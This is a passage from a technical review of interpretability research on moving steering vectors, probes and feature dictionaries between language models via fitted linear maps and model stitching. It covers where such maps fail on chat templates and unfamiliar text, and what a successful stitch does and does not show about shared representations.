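1. Sample 100,000 tokens from the vocabulary that the two models share.
2. Take each token's vector from the unembedding matrix of both models.
3. Fit a linear map, without an offset, from one model's unembedding vectors to the other's by least squares.
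4. Multiply the steering vector by the map's matrix and add the result to the second model's residual stream.

Adding a token's unembedding vector to the final residual stream raises that token's score. A vector added at an earlier layer can also reach the output through the residual stream. So if a steering vector mostly raises the scores of certain tokens, a map that matches the two models' vocabularies should transfer it to the other model.

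Lee and colleagues tested whether steering vectors work on another model, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their vectors covered seven behaviors, such as flattery and preferring immediate rewards. One question for the latter offers a million dollars today or a billion dollars in a year. They applied the vectors at several strengths and measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that shows the behavior. Vectors from the 1B and 3B models usually affected the 8B model in similar ways to its own vectors.

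They also used transferred vectors to reduce toxic text in the four GPT-2 models, on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce it. The results were again mostly similar to those from the models' own vectors. Both sets of results are shown in plots, which mainly compare the transferred vectors with the target model's own.

The words nearest to a transferred vector also make sense. The vector for preferring immediate rewards, moved from the 8B model to the 3B model, lies close to "simpler" and "immediate". Its opposite, taken from a later layer, lies close to "Wait" and "waiting".

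It is surprising that this works, because an unembedding vector is used to read from the residual stream and a steering vector to write to it. The same map converts both correctly only if it is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. Lee and colleagues' other results suggest that this is roughly true in the families they steered. They computed the cosine similarities among 20,000 tokens in each model and compared them across models. The similarities agreed closely between GPT-2 models and between the unembeddings of Llama 3 models, but much less between Gemma-2 models. Emb2Emb may therefore fail on Gemma-2, where Lee and colleagues didn't try steering. On Gemma-2, Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues used maps between residual streams.

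The method also uses the same matrix at every layer, although work on the tuned lens suggests that a feature's direction can change with depth. Comparing it with a stitch fitted at the steering layer would show how much using a single matrix worsens steering.

### Between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker moved steering vectors between the same three models they used for probes. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the beginning of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from negative to positive words.

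Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also disturbs the model more, so the vectors were compared at strengths that changed the predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. The table shows the transferred vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own vector. "Wrong matrix" means the matrix that is correct for probes.

| Vector moved | Truthfulness, correct rule | Truthfulness, wrong matrix | Sentiment, correct rule | Sentiment, wrong matrix |
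|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 64 | 61 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama to Gemma | 44 | 30 | 72 | 32 |
| Qwen to Llama | 54 | 39 | 65 | 45 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 53 | 21 | 70 | 28 |
| Gemma to Llama | 62 | −13 | 70 | 5 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 69 | −3 | 81 | 7 |

Every vector transferred with the correct rule steered in the right direction and kept 44 to 93% of the effect. Vectors from Gemma did almost nothing or slightly reversed the effect when transferred with the wrong matrix.

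Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, or 9 of 12 when Sadeghi and Becker measured the probes on a scale that doesn't flatten out near perfect accuracy. This comparison is rough because probe performance and steering performance are different quantities. A plausible reason for the difference is that a probe ignores errors in every direction it doesn't read, while each wrong component of a steering vector also pushes the model and uses up part of the allowed disturbance.

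Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on text closer to the task might therefore transfer more of the effect, though Sadeghi and Becker didn't test this.

A transferred vector can also work when it doesn't resemble the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 (from Llama) and −0.02 (from Qwen) with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of that vector's effect. Gemma's own vector seems to have a large component unrelated to sentiment, and the transferred vectors point away from that component. Judging the transfers by cosine similarity alone would wrongly count them as failures.

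The results were less consistent for a third behavior, admitting ignorance. On factual questions that a model answered incorrectly and inconsistently, its own steering vector raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random vector causing the same disturbance raised it by 1 to 9 points. Vectors from another model achieved 30 to 79% of the gain from the model's own vector.

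### Other tests across families

A shared feature dictionary can replace the affine map. Jiralerspong and Bricken used such a dictionary to translate a steering vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, from Llama to Qwen. With the translated vector, Qwen behaved much like Llama did with the original. They present this as a check on the dictionary and show it for only one personality trait, so it gives little evidence of how often such translations would fail.

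*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translates steering vectors from a collection of concept directions in another model. Of the several kinds of map it compares, an orthogonal map did best. Averaged over layers, this map trailed the target model's own vectors by 5.6 points on a measure of how faithfully steering produces the intended concept, though it beat them at layer 3. Linear regression gave weaker and less consistent gains. In Murphy and Brostow's word-direction tests, by contrast, ridge regression was usually slightly ahead of a rotation. Regression shrinks poorly predicted directions, and this may matter more when steering with concepts.

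*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes a larger study in which Agarwal (2026) moved concept directions among five models, in all 20 ordered pairs. Transferred vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time at the best strength for each pair, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors, but the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). A baseline scored 65.7%, so even the models' own vectors barely improved on it. This small gap makes it hard to tell good transfers from bad ones, and a success rate doesn't measure how strongly a vector changes the model.

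### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues ask how different in size two models can be before linear transfer fails. *VERS* (2026) tests a much larger gap than the Gemma pair, using reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. It takes a direction that reduces passages of self-doubt in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and maps it into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters.

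The mapped direction shortened the output by 30 to 35% in all three larger models, after its strength was tuned separately for each. A random direction sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps must have preserved something specific to the original direction.

A difference-of-means vector built directly on the larger models saved less, 26.7% for the 8B model and 25.9% for the 30B model. There was no such run for the 235B model. The two vectors come from different methods, so this comparison doesn't show that transferring a vector improves it. The better method probably explains the advantage, because the difference-of-means vector also saved less when *VERS* built it on the smallest model and mapped it up.

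The test also can't show whether the larger models still reason as well when steered. They answered 97.8 to 99.2% of the questions correctly without steering, which leaves almost no room to detect a benefit and suggests that the questions were too easy to reveal moderate harm.

### Reusing a vector without a map

Steering vectors, like SAEs and probes, can work unchanged on closely related versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a steering vector for every layer to improve mathematical reasoning, then swapped the vectors among the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, separately for the 1.5B and 7B sizes. It did the same with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The models in each group have the same width and depth.

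Each result is a fraction of the gain that the receiving model gets from its own vectors, so 0 means no improvement and a negative value means harm. In most cases, vectors from the other model produced a clear gain. For models this closely related, trying those vectors unchanged takes less work than fitting a map.

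## On which tokens and texts does a fitted map fail?

A fitted map is least reliable on tokens and kinds of text that were rare or missing in the data used to fit it. The clearest measurement is from NinaXander, where Pythia runs the first five layers and RWKV runs the rest. The joined model's next-token loss exceeds RWKV's own by 0.12 nats on the kind of text used to train the adapter and by 1.38 nats on Wikipedia articles. Chat-template tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, may also be a weak point, but there is less evidence for this.

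### Why the fitting text matters

In direct matching, each kind of token influences the fit in proportion to how often it occurs and how much its vectors vary, as each feature does. This weighting matters because an affine map is only an approximation, and the best approximation depends on the vectors it has to fit. If one affine map were exactly right for all text, fitting on any sufficiently varied text would find it.

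For example, suppose both models have width one. On ordinary words the back value is 2 times the front value, but on chat markers it is 5 times the front value. Front values average 0 and have a variance of 1 for both kinds of token. The result of least squares depends on the share of markers in the fitting text:

| Share of markers | Fitted multiplier | R² on ordinary words | R² on markers |
|---|---|---|---|
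| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 2.03 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

When 1% of tokens are markers, R² over all positions is 0.98, so the map's poor conversion of markers doesn't show in the overall score. Adding more markers makes the map convert them better but ordinary words worse, because no single multiplier suits both.

A worse case is a direction that doesn't vary at all in the fitting text, such as one that identifies a marker the text never contains. The data then don't determine where the map should send that direction, and more text of the same kind doesn't help. Ridge regression sends it to zero. A map trained in small steps, like those of Chen and colleagues, largely keeps its starting values for that direction, because they hardly affect the error.

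A map with a good average fit can still fail on a task. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two thirds of the way through each model. According to Kotama and colleagues, the map reached an R² of 0.883 on normalized vectors, but putting the converted vectors into the larger model lowered its performance on multi-step reasoning questions. Rescaling them to the larger model's usual length didn't solve the problem. The task may depend on the 12% of variance that the map misses, or the smaller model may not have computed what the larger one needs, and R² can't distinguish these explanations.

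### Chat templates

Chen and colleagues also fitted a map between the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used it to move steering vectors for following instructions such as rules about capital letters. They computed each vector from the last token of the prompt, then tested whether the vector made the model follow an instruction that the prompt didn't contain.

The transferred vectors never did better than the receiving model's own vectors. For some instructions they did equally well, and for others they still did better than no steering. Instructions about capital letters transferred most easily from the larger model to the smaller one. Transfer from the smaller model to the larger one was generally weak, even for many instructions where the larger model's own vector worked well.

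Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template is the problem. They fitted the map on web text with special tokens masked, so the fit never included the markers that surround a chat prompt, and the map may convert the vectors at those positions badly. Their more successful language vectors were averages over ordinary words in parliamentary speeches, which are much closer to web text.

If a steering vector is the difference between the average last-token vectors of two sets of prompts with the same template, whatever the template always adds to those vectors cancels in the subtraction. The error in converting the steering vector must then come from what differs between the sets, which is the model's record of the instruction at the end of the prompt. A map fitted on web text could convert this record badly if the model stores it in directions that hardly vary on ordinary words.

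The experiment is also small. Chen and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals are wide, that some vectors come from only about ten pairs of prompts, and that the transfer compounds the noise. For example, if 5 of 10 responses follow an instruction, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 81%. Chen and colleagues left refitting the map on chat-templated text to future work. Bello and colleagues included chat conversations when they fitted a map for the chat versions of these models, so trying both maps on the same instruction vectors would test the conjecture.

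It makes sense to mask special tokens because a few of them, such as beginning-of-text markers, have extremely long vectors. When tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Mistral-7B included the tokens with the longest vectors, one SAE's mean squared error rose from about 1,300 to 724,000. A beginning-of-text marker has the same vector in every text because nothing comes before it, so a joined model could skip the map there and use the back model's own vector.

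Chat markers also differ between model families, which adds to the problem of mismatched tokens. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which trains one model to imitate another, formats each conversation in each model's own template. Copying one model's formatted prompt into the other can misplace the boundaries between speakers or duplicate the end marker. Someone fitting a stitch on chat text from two families would also have to choose between separate formatting and copying, and would need a rule for which markers to pair.

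### From instructions to Wikipedia

Kotama and colleagues measured perplexity on Alpaca, the only text they had trained their adapter on, and on WikiText, a collection of good-quality Wikipedia articles. The table shows results for the joined models with five front layers on 512-token passages. The last two columns give the increase in loss over the back model alone, in nats, which corrects for WikiText being harder for every model.

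| Model | Alpaca | WikiText | Increase on Alpaca | Increase on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 3.42 | 11.33 | | |
| Pythia alone | 5.19 | 16.22 | | |
| Pythia into RWKV, adapter | 3.85 | 45.00 | 0.12 | 1.38 |
| Pythia into RWKV, affine map refitted on each text | 3.86 | 21.73 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| RWKV into Pythia, adapter | 6.40 | 93.87 | 0.21 | 1.76 |

The adapter reduces performance slightly on Alpaca and substantially on WikiText, in both directions. The Alpaca results may overstate how well the original models perform, since developers had tuned both on data that overlaps with Alpaca.

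Passage length doesn't explain the gap between the joined model and RWKV on WikiText. At 2,048 tokens, the perplexity of Pythia into RWKV improves to 34.78 and RWKV's own improves to 8.27, so the loss gap is 1.44 nats, about the same as on shorter passages. On Alpaca, the joined model is still close to RWKV at 512 tokens, although the adapter was trained on passages of only 112 tokens.

One possible cause is the adapter's standardization, which uses averages and standard deviations from Alpaca in its first and last steps. If the averages on WikiText differ, every converted vector is shifted, however good the matrices in between are. Recomputing the statistics on a sample of WikiText would show how much of the gap this explains.

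### Is the problem the text or the type of map?

The refitted affine map halves the perplexity on WikiText, but it differs from the adapter in both its fitting text and its form. On Alpaca, where both maps were fitted on the same kind of text, they nearly tie, at 3.85 and 3.86. The nonlinear adapter therefore has no general disadvantage in this configuration, and the change of fitting text is the more likely reason for the improvement. Still, a nonlinear network may make larger errors than an affine map on vectors unlike those it was trained on. Separating the two effects would require testing the Alpaca-fitted affine map on WikiText and training the adapter on WikiText.

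Refitting still leaves 0.65 of the 1.38 nats. The fit used 39,936 tokens, about ten for each fitted number in an output coordinate, which may be too few for varied text. The two models may also be less closely related on encyclopedia articles than on instructions. Refitting on new text doesn't fix every map, since the refitted map brought no gain over the adapter when RWKV ran first.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) isolates the effect of the texts used to build a map, although only within single models. The lenses it studies read a predicted token from an intermediate vector, as the tuned lens does, but their linear map is an average of derivatives over sample texts. For Ministral-3-8B, a lens built from 100 English texts and one built from 100 Chinese texts gave different top tokens on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses built from different texts in the same language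 disagreed on only 1 to 10%. Using 300 texts instead of 100 left the disagreement between languages about the same. The choice of text can also change which language the model appears to be using internally.

Gorbett and Jana measured how much a small amount of the right text helps. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and trained a classifier on one model's vectors. They then mapped another model's vectors into the first model's space and applied the classifier unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the vectors come from a Qwen embedding model and the classifier belongs to an OpenAI one:

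| Task | OpenAI model's own vectors | Map fitted on the task's text | Map fitted on generic text | Generic text plus 128 task texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 96.4 | 95.6 | 58.4 | 83.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.2 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 99.1 | 98.7 | 66.7 | 95.8 |

In the table, a map fitted on generic text (Wikipedia and film reviews) does far better than guessing but loses 13 to 38 points, and using 128 task texts recovers two thirds to nine tenths of that loss. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task, but the table supports a weaker claim. On a fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the generic map did as well for this pair (64.0%) as the OpenAI model's own vectors (62.4%). These tests use one final vector per text, so the results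 may not carry over to a stitch in the middle of a model, which has to convert every token.

### Checking a map before relying on it

Chen and colleagues measured loss on text from the same web collection as their fitting text, so their results don't show how the joined models do on chat, code or other languages. The reused Pythia probes did badly on the code and language datasets, which is a reason for caution. A better test would also measure loss on a kind of text that the fit didn't include and compare it with the back model's own loss on that text.

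Some of the failure may come from the transferred tool rather than the map. *VERS* trained an autoencoder on web and chat text to describe a model's vectors in words and rebuild them from the description. It explained 66% of the variance on new web text and 60% on new chat text, but only 30% on reasoning traces from the same model. A tool that works poorly on some kind of text in its original model will do no better after a transfer, so it makes sense to test it on that text in the original model first.

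Average loss can also hide a failure on a few tokens. If 1% of the tokens follow a chat marker and the loss there rises by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.05, much less than the 0.21 to 0.92 that the six stitches add overall. Reporting loss separately for special tokens, rare words and code would reveal such a failure. Ognev and colleagues similarly broke down the results for their shared feature dictionary by token frequency, content type and position. In every group, the four models agreed on 52 to 60 of the 128 active features.

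A loss breakdown doesn't show where the errors start, because attention carries them from a badly converted vector to later tokens. To find the source, one can run both models on the same text and replace the converted vectors at one kind of token with the back model's own. If replacing only the template markers removes most of the excess loss, the map's poor conversion of those markers is causing most of it.

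The remedy is then to refit the map with more of the missing text, or with a larger weight on that text's tokens in the squared error. The map then has to be tested again on the original text, because the change can make it worse there, as the 50% share of markers did in the example. If no compromise works, separate maps for separate kinds of text may be better.

Refitting on the texts that define a probe or steering vector is riskier. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text so that a transferred direction could work only if both models already encoded the concept along corresponding directions. For chat models, fitting on ordinary conversations would supply the missing template tokens without using the prompts that define the vector.

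## What does a working stitch prove about the two models?

A working stitch shows that a simple conversion of the front model's vectors preserves the distinctions that the back model's later layers need. It doesn't by itself show that the two models represent the same things. The usual, stronger inference is that if the map is simple and the back model still works, the front model must already have stored the same information in a similar form. Chen and colleagues use a version of this argument when they take the low next-token loss of their joined models as support for weak universality.

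Two studies of image networks challenge the inference that models represent information similarly if they can be stitched together. One shows that stitching can join networks that rely on entirely different information. The other shows that a stitching map trained on the task can produce vectors that the network supplying the later layers never normally receives. Neither study tested language models.

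### Stitching colors, photographs and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching could distinguish networks known to rely on different information. They trained the networks on pictures of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. In one network's training pictures, only the digit predicted the label, and in another's, only the color did.

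They then joined the color network's first layers to the digit network's last layers. They trained the stitch on pictures in which the background color always matched the digit, with every 0 on red and every 1 on green. Wherever they placed the stitch, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone, which by the usual standard means the two networks were fully compatible.

The color network might still have passed on some information about shapes, so Smith and colleagues ran a second test without any digits. They trained the stitch on plain colored squares, with a back network that reads digits in grayscale pictures. The joined network scored 100%, compared with 99.0% for the back network on its own task. They also replaced the front network with artificial data, made of one random vector for each of ten classes plus noise, and were able to stitch these vectors into the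 digit network too.

An affine map can connect two unrelated networks if their vectors form a few well-separated clusters. Suppose the front network sorts photographs into three kinds, with vectors clustered at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The back network sorts birdsong into three species and expects vectors near (5, 5), (2, 0) and (0, 7). A matrix with rows (−3, −5) and (−5, 2) and an offset of (5, 5) maps each photograph cluster to a different species, although photographs and birdsong have nothing in common.

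In general, an affine map from *d* coordinates can send *d* + 1 points to any destinations, as long as the points don't all lie in a smaller affine subspace. Those destinations determine where the map sends every other point, so a fourth kind of photograph at (1, 1) would land at (−3, 2), whether or not the back network can use that vector.

Smith and colleagues stitched a photograph classifier to a birdsong classifier, with ten classes each. The combined network scored 88.4% when joined just before the final classification layer, above the birdsong network's own 78.0%. It scored between 15.4% and 75.6% at the five earlier joints. With artificial clusters, accuracy was under 5% at the first two joints of a large photograph classifier, but at least 96.6% from the third joint on. Accuracy fell when they added more noise around the clusters. They conclude that the stitches worked largely because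 the front vectors were well clustered, whatever the clusters stood for.

They reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that all of these networks had converged on a shared picture of reality, as an explanation because random noise contains no such picture.

Another experiment stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers. Tedeschini's single-tokenizer stitches do something similar with a whole vocabulary, because the back model has to produce the front model's token IDs.

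### Vectors the back network never normally receives

Balogh and Jelasity, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, started from a simple requirement. A good similarity measure should rate each layer of a network as most similar to itself, and should usually match it with the same layer of a network trained from a different random start. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision Transformers on the same pictures, then stitched their layers together in all combinations. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer, in percent:

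| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, Transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training, judged by accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

With task-loss training, a distant layer often scored as high as the corresponding one, or higher. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the network's usual vectors from those it produces for unrelated images. In most cases, the detector completely separated the task-trained stitch's vectors from the usual ones, even though the stitched network was nearly as accurate as the original. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training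 from the identity map. With direct matching, stitches that scored well produced vectors that the detector classified as normal.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching for comparing networks, but their table supports this less well for Transformers. The two perfect scores within one network are nearly guaranteed, because the identity map matches a layer to itself without error. Between two vision Transformers, direct matching judged by accuracy picked the right layer 11.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Language models are more like these Transformers than like ResNets. Balogh and Jelasity say their claims still need testing outside image processing.

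Direct matching can also be too strict, because it ignores which directions the later layers use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this criticism and calls task-loss training too forgiving. It proposes training the joined network to reproduce the back network's internal vectors from the joint up to the second-to-last layer. It also attributes the colored-digit result to standard stitching's failure to check what each network ignores. The color network ignores shape and the digit network ignores color, but pictures in which color and shape always agree can't reveal this.

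### Do the objections apply to language models?

The argument about clusters is weaker for language models, because they produce far more distinct vectors than a classifier with ten classes. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so an affine map can send at most 769 of its vectors to arbitrary destinations. Its vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens, and each token's vector also changes with the context. A map that fits 92 million positions reasonably well therefore can't be fitting each vector independently.

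This doesn't rule out a shortcut, since a stitched model can get a fairly low loss by predicting common tokens well. It also doesn't apply equally to every stitch, since Tedeschini's matrices between sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are far larger than the maps between residual streams.

The fitting method matters as much as the size. Chen and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker, and most of the other studies that moved probes and steering vectors used direct matching. Their maps could not learn which unusual vectors produce a good prediction, because the fitting never involved the back model's later layers. The next-token loss of Chen and colleagues' joined models therefore tests something the maps weren't trained to do. *KLAS*, *BridgeKV* and Tedeschini instead trained on the joined model's predictions. Tedeschini chose this method because the SAE encoder filters out information, which made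 him doubt that a reversible conversion was possible.

Smith and colleagues trained all their stitches between classifiers on task loss, but they matched vectors in another experiment. They connected the encoder of a network that compresses pictures of clothes to the decoder of one that compresses digits, and the combined network turned clothes into digit-like images. Clothes and digits have no natural pairs, so an algorithm chose the pairs by comparing the two networks' vectors. In a language model stitch, the text determines the pairs, which leaves much less freedom. Shuffling the pairs tests whether this pairing matters.

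Kotama and colleagues discuss both papers in defense of NinaXander. They note that their adapter doesn't use the task loss either, but concede that it has more capacity than the maps Smith and colleagues used. Their main argument is that a plain affine map already predicts about half the variance of the other model's vectors on new text. This is a good answer to the objection that the adapter created the correspondence, but it doesn't show that RWKV and Pythia use the shared information in the same way.

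Direct matching does not solve the problem of the colored digits. Suppose the front model recognizes French by its accented letters and the back model by its short function words. Ordinary French text has both, so the two models' vectors change together and an affine map can convert one signal into the other. On French text without accents, the back model alone would still recognize the language, but the joined model would fail. This failure would not show up in the loss on ordinary text.

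### Tedeschini's plots

Tedeschini's thesis directly examines what a task-trained stitch does inside a language model. For his single-tokenizer setup, he plotted the back model's vectors for the same tokens, both in the joined model and when the back model ran normally. He reduced the vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance, and with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighboring points together.

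In both plots, the vectors from the stitch and the back model's own vectors form separate clusters. In the PCA plot, the stitched vectors also take up a much smaller region. The clusters appear to move closer together toward the last layers. Tedeschini concludes that the stitch doesn't recreate the back model's internal state. He describes its output as an "adversarial" input that makes the frozen layers give the right answer, and calls the mechanism a shortcut.

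This matches what Balogh and Jelasity found in image classifiers, but the plots are weaker evidence than their detectors. The size of a gap in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to the real distance, and a fixed shift of all the stitched vectors could separate the clusters even if it had no effect on later layers. The single-tokenizer setup also requires unusual vectors, whatever the training method. The same plots for his stitches with filtered text and the proper tokenizers would show whether task-loss training alone has this effect.

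The plots also fit poorly with the thesis's conclusion that language models converge on linearly related internal representations. Tedeschini acknowledges that a successful stitch doesn't prove this convergence.

### Three claims that a stitch might support

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

1. The front model's vectors contain certain information, and a simple map can recover it.
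2. The back model's later layers can use the recovered information.
3. Both models use the information in the same way.

Transferred probes and R² on new text both test the first claim, and neither requires running the back model's later layers. The claim is fairly modest because a vector can contain information that the front model never uses. For example, the color network may have kept some trace of the digit shapes, which is why Smith and colleagues had to remove the digits.

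Testing the second claim, that the back model can use the converted vectors, requires running the joined model. Chen and colleagues' losses support the claim for pairs within a family, and the comparison with a Pythia model stopped early supports it for Pythia into RWKV. Steering vectors that change the back model's output support it for single directions. However, Zhang and Xin's map between two Pythia models fitted well and still made the larger model's answers worse, so recovering the vectors doesn't guarantee that the back model can use them. Adding a small amount of the converted vectors instead of replacing the originals didn't help either.

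According to Kotama and colleagues, Zhang and Xin conclude that training should optimize how the receiving model uses the vectors. That is sensible for building a system, but it means training on the task loss. The better a map learns to produce vectors that the receiving model can use, the less its success shows about what the two models had in common beforehand.

Evidence for the third claim has to come from changing something inside the models and comparing the effects. The colored digits show how the second claim can be true and the third false, since the back network made good use of vectors from a network that looked only at colors. Within language models the evidence is limited:

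- A feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small also switched off a head in GPT-2 medium, but it had the opposite effect on another head there.
- Converted word directions in Murphy and Brostow's tests changed the probabilities of other words much as the receiving model's own directions did.
- Chen and colleagues' attribution correlations compare a feature's effects in two models, but they acknowledge that this measure is purely correlational.

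Grant's Model Alignment Search tests the third claim more directly by swapping information between networks, but mainly small networks that perform counting tasks. Doing the same for a property such as whether the text is in French would mean editing that property in the front model before the joint, then comparing the effect with that of the same edit in the back model's own vectors.

### Controls that make a stitch informative

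A low loss or a high accuracy can have several causes, and each of these controls rules out one of them:

| Control | What it tests | Studies that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Whether the map converts information about the particular token | Kotama and colleagues; Murphy and Brostow |
| Untrained front network | How much the map learns by itself | Bansal and colleagues, on image networks |
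| Model stitched to itself | How much the map changes without a second model | Kotama and colleagues; Smith and colleagues; Balogh and Jelasity; *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* |
| Front model stopped early | Whether the back model's layers add anything | Kotama and colleagues |
| Held-out text | Whether the map works beyond its fitting text | Chen and colleagues; Tedeschini; Kotama and colleagues |

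Kotama and colleagues shuffled the pairs only when evaluating their adapter, while Murphy and Brostow shuffled them before fitting. Shuffling before fitting is a harder test because it also shows how well a map can do by chance. Running a joined model with a map fitted on shuffled pairs would give a baseline for next-token loss.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure how much the stitch learned that the front network didn't supply. In language models, this control would also show how much of the performance comes from knowing the current token, because the residual stream of an untrained Transformer still contains a vector for that token.

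Stitching a network to itself is a control, and what it shows depends on how the map is fitted. An affine map fitted by direct matching becomes the identity, so the test is trivial. With task-loss training, any gain over the original network must come from the map. Smith and colleagues found such a gain when they stitched the digit network to itself. They also found that the color and digit networks could each improve the other when used as the front part. This casts doubt on Bansal and colleagues' reading of a gain as proof that the front network has better representations.

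Kotama and colleagues' adapter isn't the identity when it returns a vector to the same model, so their self-stitch measures the damage from encoding and decoding. But comparing a self-stitch with a stitch between two models doesn't isolate the damage from changing models. With 25 front layers, stitching Pythia into RWKV scored 7.4 points higher on ARC-Easy than stitching RWKV into itself, possibly because Pythia is the stronger model.

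Stopping the front model early gives a baseline that Kotama and colleagues' joined models clearly beat only at some joints, so a good score means little without this comparison.

Testing the map on held-out text from the fitting source shows whether it has memorized its data. Chen and colleagues ran this test. Testing on text from another source also shows whether the map depends on regularities of the fitting text. Tedeschini ran this second test, as did Kotama and colleagues.

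Neither kind of held-out text necessarily separates cues that usually occur together, such as French accents and French function words. Separating them requires test text with the accents removed in one version and the function words replaced in another. If the two models recognize French in the same way, a map fitted on ordinary text should convert both versions well.
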